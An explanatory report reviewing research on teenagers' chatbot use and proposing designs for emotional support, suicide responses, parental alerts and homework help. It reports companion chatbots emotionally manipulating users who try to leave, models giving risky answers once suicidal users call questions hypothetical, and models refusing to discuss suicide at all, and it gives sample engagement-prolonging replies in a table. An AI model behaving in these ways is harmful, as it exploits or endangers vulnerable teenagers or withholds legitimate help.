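The main longitudinal evidence on adolescents comes from *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese study that Nagata and colleagues cite. The researchers surveyed 3,843 pupils, whose average age was 13.2, in spring and autumn 2022. Pupils who were one standard deviation more depressed in spring scored about 0.10 standard deviations higher for AI dependence in autumn, after adjusting for their dependence in spring. For anxiety, the figure was 0.08. Dependence in spring predicted a rise of only 0.02 in either depression or anxiety by autumn. The margin of error is about 0.03, so this rise can't be distinguished from zero, but a small harmful effect remains possible.

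Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary for now, but their study provides little evidence about today's chatbots. Their definition of AI included chatbots, service robots and voice assistants such as Siri. The article lists ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, among the examples given to pupils, but neither was available in spring 2022. Most pupils were probably thinking of voice assistants.

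The study also used a loose measure of dependence. Pupils rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the researchers counted anyone with an average above 2 as dependent. A pupil who chose 2 four times and 3 once would qualify. The reported rise in dependence from 17% to 24% doesn't show how many pupils had a serious problem. The findings on motives are more useful. Pupils who used AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone were more likely to become dependent later, while those who used it for fun or information weren't.

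Trials are better at showing cause and effect, but the ones so far have tested adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The version and the kind of conversation made no significant difference to loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures.

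Fang and colleagues didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may be a sign of distress rather than its cause. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up during the study. If 60 of them become heavy users, along with 140 of the other 900, then 30% of heavy users have just had a break-up, compared with 5% of light users. Heavy users would end the study lonelier on average even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

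In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults aged 18 to 72 to chat with Replika or, as a control group, to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few participants, however, a simple comparison of the groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it affected their relationships more, for better or worse, but these were their own impressions.

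The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no benefit to British adults' psychological or social health, also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy. On a reliance scale of 0 to 100, those who discussed personal matters scored about 7 points higher after the first week and 10 points higher after the fourth. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the reliance score included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and debating policy gives people less reason to want that. But this doesn't easily explain why the gap grew. People also rated the personal conversations as less helpful.

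UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which researchers asked 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

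De Freitas points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. In his own experiments, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, but the relief didn't build up over a week of daily use. The two sets of results are compatible if a chatbot makes people feel less lonely that evening but not two weeks later. A teenager could easily mistake this temporary relief for a lasting improvement.

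Longer studies give mixed results. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Using chatbots socially predicted more loneliness later when loneliness was measured with one question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that Chinese students who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety but, in the direct comparison, less loneliness.

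Teenagers who depend on AI describe a harmful cycle. In *The adaptive ecological trap*, Gong and Li (2026) interviewed 38 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, selected for signs of dependency. The pupils said that AI first met a need nobody else was meeting, and that they then lost some of their ability to cope without it, which increased the need. The sample didn't include pupils who used AI for comfort and then stopped, so the interviews can't show how often the cycle happens.

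Overall, these studies give little sign that a few weeks of chatbot use has a large effect on the average adult, good or bad. None of the trials tested teenagers, and an average could hide serious harm to a few people, as it can in research on social media. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* similarly concludes that researchers have documented dependency and displacement in some groups but haven't measured how much chatbots cause them in the population.

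Designers can act before this is settled. In several of these studies, people who were already distressed or disconnected later used AI more or became more dependent on it, so a chatbot's replies to an upset teenager should suit someone who is likely to come back.

### A reply that helps and then ends

A suitable reply has five steps: acknowledge the feeling, clarify what the problem is, offer one coping step, point to a person, and close the conversation. Nobody has tested this sequence with teenagers, so it is a proposal based on the evidence above. Here is how it might work for the boy who lost his place, beside replies that would keep him talking:

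| Step | Replies that help and then end | Replies that prolong the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | "Losing your place with everyone watching is horrible." | "It hurts me to hear that. You can always tell me anything." |
| Clarify | "Is it the laughing that keeps coming back, or having to present again on Friday?" | "Who laughed first? What did their faces look like?" |
| Offer one coping step | "Think of the last person in your class who lost their place. How often do you think about it now?" | "Let's go through it again and work out what each of them was thinking." |
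| Point to a person | "Is there a friend you could practise on? You could text, 'Can I run through my talk with you at lunch?'" | "I can be your audience every night until Friday." |
| Close | "You've got a plan for tomorrow, so this is a good place to stop. Good luck on Friday." | "Before you go, I've noticed something about the girl who laughed. Want to hear it?" |

The chatbot would spread the five steps over two or three messages and wait for him to answer the question. The first reply on the right uses relational language, and the others encourage him to co-ruminate or give him a reason to stay in the conversation.

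Acknowledging the feeling matters because the sense of being heard seems to explain much of the relief in De Freitas's experiments. The clarifying question gives the chatbot a better idea of what would help, and it may reveal that the problem is more serious than everyday distress. If the boy writes that he wants to die, the company needs a different procedure.

The coping step should match the emotion. The boy is mainly afraid of Friday, so reappraisal is a good first choice. If he were sad because his dog had died, a walk or a film might work just as well. The chatbot should suggest only one step, because a tired 15-year-old is unlikely to try any from a list of eight, though this is common sense rather than a research finding.

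Pointing him to a person takes more care. The Canadian trial suggests that contact with another student could do something for him that the chatbot can't, and Lee's survey suggests that he may need help to start. The chatbot can offer a ready-made text asking a friend to listen to his talk, which is easier than confessing that he feels stupid. It shouldn't assume that he should turn to a parent. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a cross-sectional study, found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse also tended to depend more on AI. It is safer to ask who he finds it easy to talk to. If he can't name anyone, the chatbot can suggest a teacher, a school counsellor or a helpline.

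Companies have less commercial reason to include the close than any other step. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One character wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept adults talking longer. De Freitas argues that they work by making users feel responsible for the character, and that adolescents may be especially susceptible, though he cites no test of this. A rule against these tactics would take nothing useful away from teenagers.

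Some teenagers could feel rejected when a chatbot ends a conversation. A boy who already thinks everyone is laughing at him may read "this is a good place to stop" as a sign that he is boring the chatbot too. The chatbot should therefore end the conversation only after he has something to do next, and it should answer if he writes again. If he asks once more whether everyone thinks he is stupid, it could write: "I can't know what they think, and I don't think asking me again will settle it. What time will you text your friend?" This reply is honest and avoids rewarding the question with more reassurance. A company should test it with teenagers before adopting it, because some may find it cold.

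### What the chatbot should remember

Memory can make a chatbot seem like a friend who knows the user's history. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which users experienced forgotten details and service outages as breaks in a relationship. They recommend letting users control what a companion chatbot remembers.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by letting some participants' chatbots use earlier conversations. Over four weeks, this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. A company may therefore be able to limit what its chatbot remembers about teenagers' troubles without losing much that users value. But the participants were adults in a study with a fixed schedule, so memory may matter more to a teenager who has confided in the same character for a year.

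Without memory, though, a chatbot can't detect that a boy has asked the same question five nights in a row. It would restart the sequence and reassure him again each night. One compromise is to keep a brief note of the topic for a few weeks, such as "worried about presenting", without details like who laughed. On the third night, the chatbot could say that the worry keeps coming back and that a school counsellor may be able to help more than a chatbot can. The boy should be able to see and delete the note, and the chatbot shouldn't use it to start a conversation.

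### Break reminders and session limits

New York uses the same three-hour interval as California's break reminders for minors, but for reminding users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human. China's draft rules from December 2025 proposed a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. None of the trials above tested a break reminder at any interval, and nothing in the research on adolescents suggests that harm begins after two or three hours.

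A three-hour reminder would also probably reach very few teenagers, because even the heaviest users in the device data from Maheux and colleagues averaged less than three hours a day in AI apps. It would miss a boy who spends 20 minutes every night talking to a chatbot about the same worry. California's law does no obvious harm, and companies can remind users sooner, but it shouldn't be considered much protection against emotional reliance.

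Time spent using AI may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 adults for a year and found that using AI to manage feelings explained later problematic use better than frequency of use did. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that motives matter. However, Suh and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks, because they asked about emotional use and problematic use in the same follow-up survey. The two measures also partly overlap, since most of the questions about problematic use came from a scale that covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety.

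Session limits, which end a conversation after a set time, have no better evidence behind any particular length. They also affect the wrong people if purpose matters more than time. A one-hour limit would stop a girl writing a fantasy novel with ChatGPT but not affect the boy's 20 minutes. A limit could also do harm by cutting someone off while they describe a bad day.

It would be better to trigger a reminder when the conversation seems to have stopped helping, such as when a teenager returns to the same question for the third time. The reminder should suggest something specific, since "Time for a break?" is easy to dismiss. Companies could test this quickly by randomly assigning users to timed reminders, reminders based on repetition, or no reminders, then asking the next day how they slept and whether they talked to anyone. Until someone runs such a trial, the two- and three-hour intervals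 are arbitrary.

### Limits at night

Sleep research gives better guidance than chatbot research. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommends 8 to 10 hours a night for ages 13 to 18. Puberty shifts the body clock later, so many teenagers don't feel sleepy until late in the evening, but school still starts early. A boy who has to get up at 6:30 and takes half an hour to fall asleep will get eight hours if he puts his phone down at 10:00, but only six if he stays on an app until it closes at midnight.

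Using a phone in bed seems to matter more for a teenager's sleep than using it earlier in the evening. In a 2024 study, Brosnan and colleagues used cameras to record the screen use of 79 New Zealanders aged 11 to 14. Screen use in the two hours before bed had little association with how long they slept, but every ten minutes of interactive use in bed, such as gaming or messaging, was associated with about nine minutes less sleep. Chatting with an AI is also interactive, so it probably displaces sleep in a similar way, although the study didn't examine chatbots. Nagata and colleagues report that problematic AI use and sleep problems go together in adolescents, but most of the evidence is cross-sectional, and some teenagers may open a chatbot because they can't sleep.

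This research supports a night-time limit based on when the teenager gets up, perhaps with a later limit at weekends. It doesn't show that closing one app will help teenagers sleep longer, since they may switch to another. From 2011 until the end of 2021, South Korea barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and six in the morning. In a 2018 evaluation of the law, Choi and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in how long adolescents slept. Midnight was late for a school night, and teenagers could use a parent's account or do something else online.

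A default that a family can change is therefore easier to justify than a fixed legal curfew. ChatGPT's Quiet Hours already allow this, but only after a parent has linked an account. For everyone else, the chatbot could stay available after 10 p.m. on school nights but keep its replies short, avoid questions that invite a long answer, and offer to save a homework problem for the morning.

Whatever the limit, some teenagers will open the app at two in the morning because something is wrong and everyone else is asleep. A screen that says only that ChatGPT is unavailable until seven turns them away when they have the fewest alternatives. The screen should also show a helpline that is open at night, and let them into the chat if they write that they need help now.

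## Responding to suicidal statements and involving parents

When a teenager tells a chatbot that she wants to die, offering one coping step and a friendly close is not enough. The company has to decide what the model should ask, whom it should connect her to, and whether to tell her parents even if she objects. Researchers know a fair amount about how to ask teenagers about suicide, but much less about whether a referral or a message to parents helps. Almost none of the evidence comes from real conversations between teenagers and chatbots.

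### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Adults often worry that asking a teenager about suicide will lead the teenager to consider it. *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005) reports a trial, led by the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould, that tested this with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm that a treatment causes.) The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide, and surveyed the students again two days later.

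Students who had been asked about suicide were almost exactly as distressed afterwards as those who hadn't. Two days later, 4.7% of those asked reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a rise of two or three percentage points, but it doesn't support the idea that asking is dangerous.

The students at highest risk may even have benefited. Depressed students who got the questions were less distressed than those who didn't, and students who had attempted suicide before reported fewer suicidal thoughts if they got the questions. Gould told PsychiatryOnline that being asked may have been a relief. These subgroups were small, so this is weak evidence of a benefit and less reliable than the main result. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a trial with London family-practice patients who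 had signs of depression, also found no sign that asking does harm.

In the school programme, adults could follow up a worrying answer to the questionnaire, but a chatbot may be the only one to see such an answer. The trial is still a good reason for a chatbot to ask directly when a teenager seems to be having suicidal thoughts, as long as it can respond properly if the answer is yes.

### Imitation and safe messaging

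Asking about suicide is different from describing it. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after news coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting about suicide had no clear association with deaths.

Teenagers may be especially prone to imitation. In 2014, Gould and colleagues published a study of 48 suicide clusters among Americans aged 13 to 20. Local newspapers had printed more stories about suicide after the first death in a cluster than after similar suicides outside clusters, and the stories were more prominent and detailed. The study was observational, so it can't show that the coverage caused the later deaths.

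Safe-messaging guidelines tell journalists how to write about suicide without encouraging it. They advise leaving out methods and locations, not presenting suicide as a solution or as the result of a single cause, and including sources of help. Many also recommend stories of people who got through a crisis. Trials with mostly adult participants suggest that these stories can slightly reduce suicidal thoughts in vulnerable readers.

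Nobody has tested whether a private conversation with a chatbot has the same effects as a news story. But a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can give details that fit one teenager's situation, and she loses nothing of value if it leaves them out. It should leave them out of fiction and role-play too.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) at the Crisis Text Line counselling service, reviews tests in which researchers told a chatbot that they were at risk and then called their questions hypothetical or academic. Many models answered despite the earlier statement. Once a teenager has said she is suicidal, the model should take that into account for the rest of the conversation, whatever reason she gives for a later question.

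The opposite mistake is to refuse to discuss suicide at all. Zuromski and colleagues also describe models that wouldn't answer "What is suicide?" A pupil writing about *Romeo and Juliet* should be able to discuss why the characters die, and a boy worried about a friend needs to know the warning signs.

### Whether teenagers follow up a referral

Many chatbots respond to a suicidal message with a helpline number. According to Zuromski and colleagues, no study has examined whether young people use the services chatbots recommend. Among interviewed adults who had turned to chatbots in a crisis, none had contacted a crisis line the chatbot suggested, and some had found the suggestion distressing.

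Gould and colleagues surveyed 519 New York high-school students for a 2006 article and found that only about 2% had ever used a hotline. The students who felt most hopeless or were coping worst objected to hotlines the most.

Referrals from people seem to work better. In a later study of students identified as at risk by a school screening, nearly 70% of those the team referred to a mental health professional followed through. The two figures measure different things, and the screened students had about two years to get help. But they suggest that a company should do more than show a phone number on the screen.

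One alternative is a warm handoff, in which the chatbot opens a live connection to a human counsellor so that the teenager doesn't have to start again somewhere else. A chatbot could also ask why she is reluctant to contact a helpline and address her concern. She might fear that a counsellor will call her parents or send her to hospital. Outside chatbots, programmes that identify and address such fears have shown promise, but nobody has tested either approach with teenagers and chatbots.

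Even a successful handoff may have limited benefit. Human text services reduce distress in the short term, and young people find them helpful, but Zuromski and colleagues report that there isn't enough evidence to say whether these services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

### How many young people ask chatbots for help

In a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*). The unweighted share was 10% at ages 12 to 14 and 19% at ages 15 to 17.

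*Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by several of the same researchers, put the figure at 13.1% in February and March 2025. Of these users, 65.5% asked for advice at least monthly, compared with 42.8% in the later survey. People who asked at least monthly therefore made up about 8.6% of all respondents in the first survey and 8.2% in the second. The growth seems to have come almost entirely from people who ask less than once a month, although the wording of the questions also changed slightly.

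In the later survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Even so, a doctor may have known that some of them were struggling, since about 29% had talked to one about their mental health in the previous six months.

Neither survey shows how many of these young people were suicidal, because both asked about advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. But suicidal thoughts are common enough that some teenagers will express them to any popular chatbot. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of US high-school students had considered attempting suicide and 9.5% had attempted it.

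### How chatbots answered simulated emergencies

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 popular chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. A researcher played a teenager in three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and a problem with drugs or alcohol. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

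| Paediatricians' judgement | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised the need for more urgent care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 73% | 11% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 93% | 42% |

The companions did worse even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. The differences are large enough to trust despite the small sample, but each chatbot had only one conversation about each emergency. The paediatricians' ratings also can't show what a real teenager would have done next. Nine of the 15 companions had a minimum age of 18, so some makers might argue that their products were never meant for teenagers, but only five had any process for checking a user's age.

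Brewster and colleagues analysed their data between March and July 2025, so their figures don't describe current models. The closest thing to a repeat of their study is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* by Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026). It used 112 written cases at four levels of urgency to test how well chatbots judge the urgency of a single message, so it can't replace a test of whole conversations with a teenager. Zuromski and colleagues report that newer chatbots are much better at answering explicit statements such as "I want to end it", but still miss hints spread across several messages.

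Families have sued AI companies over several deaths. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI, which agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. OpenAI has denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

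Allegations and settlements don't establish what caused a death. Nagata and colleagues conclude that research so far doesn't point to AI as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. But if OpenAI's count is right, the case shows that referrals may achieve little when nobody checks whether the teenager has followed them up.

### The case for alerting parents

Alerting a parent gets another person involved even when the teenager won't ask for help. A parent can sit with her through the night, lock away anything dangerous, and take her to a doctor in the morning, none of which a chatbot can do. Parents may also know about earlier crises that she hasn't mentioned. *Screening Youth for Suicide Risk* (2014) notes that such information helps clinicians assess a young person's risk.

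Suicide is irreversible, which justifies acting on weaker evidence than usual. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that its parental alerts would sometimes be false alarms and argued that this was better than staying silent. Meta gives much the same reason in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), and will alert a parent even if a teenager's intent is ambiguous.

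Alerts can only help families with linked accounts, and even those parents may not receive one. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a test in which conversations about suicide produced no alert.

### What teenagers may stop saying

A teenager may not confide in a chatbot if she expects it to tell her parents. In a 1997 experiment, Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 Californian high-school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. In one version the doctor promised complete confidentiality, in another he promised it with exceptions, and in a third he didn't mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise.

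The share of students willing to see the doctor again is even more useful to a designer. It was 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 62% with the conditional promise and 72% with the complete one. A company that sends alerts can't honestly promise complete confidentiality, but it can explain the exceptions in advance. In this experiment, the conditional promise raised willingness to return about half as much as the complete one.

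Teenagers may also avoid health care if they don't want their parents to know about it. In 2002, Diane Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. 59% said they would stop using some or all of the services, or delay tests or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking contraception. The girls were predicting their own behaviour, and contraception is a different matter from suicide. But a 2007 analysis of a national survey by Jocelyn Lehrer and colleagues found that, among teenagers who had gone without medical care, those with suicidal thoughts were more likely to give not wanting their parents to know as a reason. So alerting parents may discourage the teenagers who most need to speak up.

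Teenagers who feel betrayed by an alert may tell their parents less afterwards, which could damage the parents' best source of information. In a study published in 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. What parents knew about their children's lives came mostly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from questions or rules. The study measured ordinary family life at one point in time, though, so it doesn't show that a single alert in a crisis would make a teenager tell her parents less.

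How much these objections matter depends on how many teenagers alerts would deter from confiding. Suppose 100 suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot that never told anyone. If alerts deter the same proportion as in Ford's experiment, about 16 would say nothing and 84 would still confide. If 20 of those 84 get help only because of the alerts, the alerts do more good than harm, even if a chatbot without alerts would have persuaded all 16 of the others to get help.

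But Ford compared promising confidentiality with not mentioning it, and knowing that a parent will be alerted deters teenagers more than hearing nothing about confidentiality. If alerts stop 60 of the 100 from speaking up and help the same share of the remaining 40, only about ten teenagers benefit. The policy would then fail if the chatbot would have got help for more than ten of the 60 without alerts. No company has published the figures needed to tell which case is more realistic, and the calculation leaves out any harm that a parent does after reading the alert.

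### When home is unsafe

Some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home. In a 2021 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 11% of high-school students said a parent or another adult at home had physically abused them during the pandemic. Abuse makes suicidal thoughts more likely, so teenagers whom a classifier flags are probably more likely than average to live with someone who hurts them.

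An alert could also lead a parent to discover something a teenager has kept private. A father who is told only that his son may be at risk might search the boy's phone and learn that he is gay. If the father is hostile, the boy could lose his home.

OpenAI's rules offer partial protection. According to the company's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can link accounts with only one parent at a time, so a girl whose parents live apart could choose the safer one. She can also unlink at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent, so a girl whose father pressed her to link can't unlink without him finding out.

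Zuromski and colleagues say that researchers haven't adequately studied how a chatbot could recognise when involving parents is dangerous. The simplest method is to ask the teenager whether anyone at home would make things worse if they knew. Some will say yes just to prevent an alert, so a yes shouldn't cancel it automatically. But it should lead a human reviewer to consider contacting another adult, a child-protection service or, if the teenager may act soon, the emergency services.

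### How to design an alert

An alert can tell a parent that there is a problem without revealing the conversation. OpenAI's alert includes a brief description of the concern and sources of support. Meta's leaves out the teenager's exact message, according to The Next Web (2026). This protects details that a parent doesn't need to know, such as whom the teenager has a crush on. But if the alert is too vague, the parent can't distinguish a passing thought from a plan for tonight. The company could solve this by stating how urgent the concern is and what to do first, for example "Stay with her tonight and call this number", without quoting the teenager.

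Warning a teenager before alerting her parents gives her a chance to tell them herself. OpenAI already does something similar for adults. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets a user choose an adult whom the company can notify in a crisis. ChatGPT first warns the user that the company may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. OpenAI does not describe such a step for its alerts to parents.

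If the company warns a girl before it alerts her mother, she has a chance to tell her mother herself, which preserves the voluntary disclosure that Stattin and Kerr found so important. But she could also use the warning to deny everything, unlink her account or attempt suicide before anyone arrives. A short delay between the warning and the alert therefore makes sense when she has suicidal thoughts but no plan. If the danger is immediate, the company should tell her while it sends the alert.

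Human review is necessary because most automatic flags would probably be wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. At that rate, the same would be true of 1,500 of every million teenagers with linked accounts. If a classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would produce 1,350 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

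A reviewer can read the surrounding conversation and dismiss the history essays and song lyrics. But a stranger then reads a teenager's private messages, and the review takes time. Even OpenAI's one-hour target is slow for someone in immediate danger, so the model has to direct the teenager to emergency help without waiting for the reviewer.

A trusted adult chosen in advance would help most when a parent is part of the problem. OpenAI limits its Trusted Contact feature to users aged 18 and over, but a similar feature could let teenagers nominate an aunt or a school counsellor. Adult users can choose anyone over 18 who accepts the invitation within a week. That rule would be too loose for a 14-year-old, who might choose a 19-year-old boyfriend or someone who is exploiting her.

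Parents have legal responsibility for a teenager and are usually nearest at night, so replacing them by default with the chosen adult would be hard to justify. A reasonable arrangement is to alert the linked parent and the chosen adult together, and leave out the parent only when a reviewer has reason to think home is unsafe. The company would have to check who the chosen adult is. Nobody has compared these designs in a trial, so the combination of human review, no transcript, an early warning to the teenager and a second adult is a judgement about how to keep most of the benefit while reducing the harm.

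### Passive thoughts, a stated plan and an ambiguous remark

Clinicians usually assess how severe and immediate the danger is, provide crisis resources, and encourage a young person to involve a parent or another trusted adult. A chatbot can follow the same order, but it needs different replies for different degrees of danger. Clinicians and teenagers should test the replies proposed below before a company uses them.

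| | Passive thoughts | A stated plan | An ambiguous remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her message | She wishes she didn't exist | She intends to kill herself tonight | "You won't have to put up with me much longer" |
| First reply | "That sounds very hard to carry. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" | "You could be in danger right now. Is there someone near you who you feel safe with?" | "What do you mean by that? Are you thinking about suicide?" |
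| Next step | Ask whether she has decided to act, make a short plan for the night and offer a live counsellor | Call emergency services, and connect her to a counsellor while she waits | Respond to what she meant |
| Who is told | An adult she chooses, in her own words if possible | A reviewer at once, then a parent or another safe adult | Nobody, unless her answer or earlier messages suggest danger |

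Passive suicidal thoughts are wishes to be dead or to disappear, with no intention to act. If a teenager describes such thoughts, the model should still ask her directly about suicide, because she may have said only what felt safe. If she has decided to act or has a time in mind, the model should treat this as a stated plan. Otherwise it can help her write down signs that the thoughts are getting worse, what has helped before and whom she can contact. It can offer a text to send, such as "I've been having some scary thoughts. Can you come and sit with me?" In the United States she can also call or text 988 at any hour.

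A single message about passive suicidal thoughts shouldn't automatically trigger an alert to parents. One in five high-school students considers suicide in a given year, so automatic alerts would go to a great many families, and many teenagers would learn to keep quiet. A reviewer should look at the conversation if the thoughts keep coming back, if they are getting stronger, or if the teenager has attempted suicide before.

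When she states a plan, the model should keep its replies short. It should ask her to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself and to go to another person. It shouldn't ask for details of the method, argue about whether life is worth living, or make her promise to stay safe. It should be honest about the alert: "A person on the safety team will read this and may contact your mum. Would that put you in danger?" It should keep answering until someone is with her, rather than close the conversation as it would after an ordinary bad day.

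Chatbots still do poorly with ambiguous remarks. When Common Sense Media (2025) tested four leading chatbots, they overlooked warning signs, which it called "missed breadcrumbs". The model should therefore consider a remark together with what came before it. If a teenager writes "This maths test is killing me", the model doesn't need to ask about suicide, and asking every time would teach teenagers that the chatbot overreacts. But if a girl writes the same sentence just after saying that nobody would miss her, the model should ask about suicide.

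If the teenager replies that she meant she is moving to her father's house, the model can accept this and talk about the move, but it should take her original remark into account if she drops another hint. If she writes "forget it", the model can give her the helpline number once and say that she can still talk about it. It should pass the conversation to a reviewer if her earlier messages were worrying.

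## Helping with schoolwork without replacing learning

Most teenagers' conversations with chatbots are about ordinary problems, such as homework. A chatbot can finish a maths worksheet in seconds, but a pupil who copies the answers gets the marks and misses the practice the teacher set the worksheet to provide.

### Why effort helps people learn

Trying to recall something usually fixes it in memory better than rereading it, though rereading can produce better results at first. In 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had university students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. The students who reread it remembered more after five minutes (81% compared with 75%) but less after a week (42% compared with 56%).

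Explaining a step to oneself also helps, because it exposes gaps that are easy to miss when reading. In 1994 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each line of a text about the circulation of blood, while 10 others read the text twice. Those who explained it learned more, although the groups were tiny and explaining takes longer than reading.

Scaffolding is help that a teacher withdraws as the learner's skill grows. A tutor might do the first step of a problem for a beginner, only name that step the next day, and say nothing the day after. A chatbot that supplies answers does the same share of the work every time. So does one that gives a hint on every problem for months, and its users may come to depend on the hints.

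### What happened in a Turkish high school

The best-known test of these ideas with teenagers is the field experiment mentioned earlier, from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). It involved nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

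The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with different hidden instructions. The average scores, out of 100, were roughly:

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without help |
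|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had only their books, with a margin of error from about 9% worse to 7% better. GPT Tutor's hints therefore seem to have prevented the harm without improving learning.

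*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier draft by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, gives GPT Tutor's instructions, which were to ask what the student had tried so far, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution. GPT Tutor also had the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. GPT Base had neither these instructions nor the teachers' notes, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

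Students with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. GPT-4 got these problems right only 51% of the time, but students did no worse on exam topics where it had made more logical errors. Bastani and colleagues infer that the harm came from copying rather than from learning wrong methods. If so, the problem remains even though models are now far better at maths, since a reliable answer is even more tempting to copy.

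Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't. A company therefore can't judge a study tool by asking teenagers whether it helped.

The experiment has some limits. The exam came straight after practice, so it doesn't show what students remembered a week later. All the students attended one school, where about three quarters had two parents with degrees and most had private tutors.

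### Later trials

Later trials with adolescents have mostly tested AI designed for teaching and have had better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the education company Eedi ran with 165 British pupils aged 13 to 15. When pupils got a maths question wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and a person checked every message LearnLM wrote.

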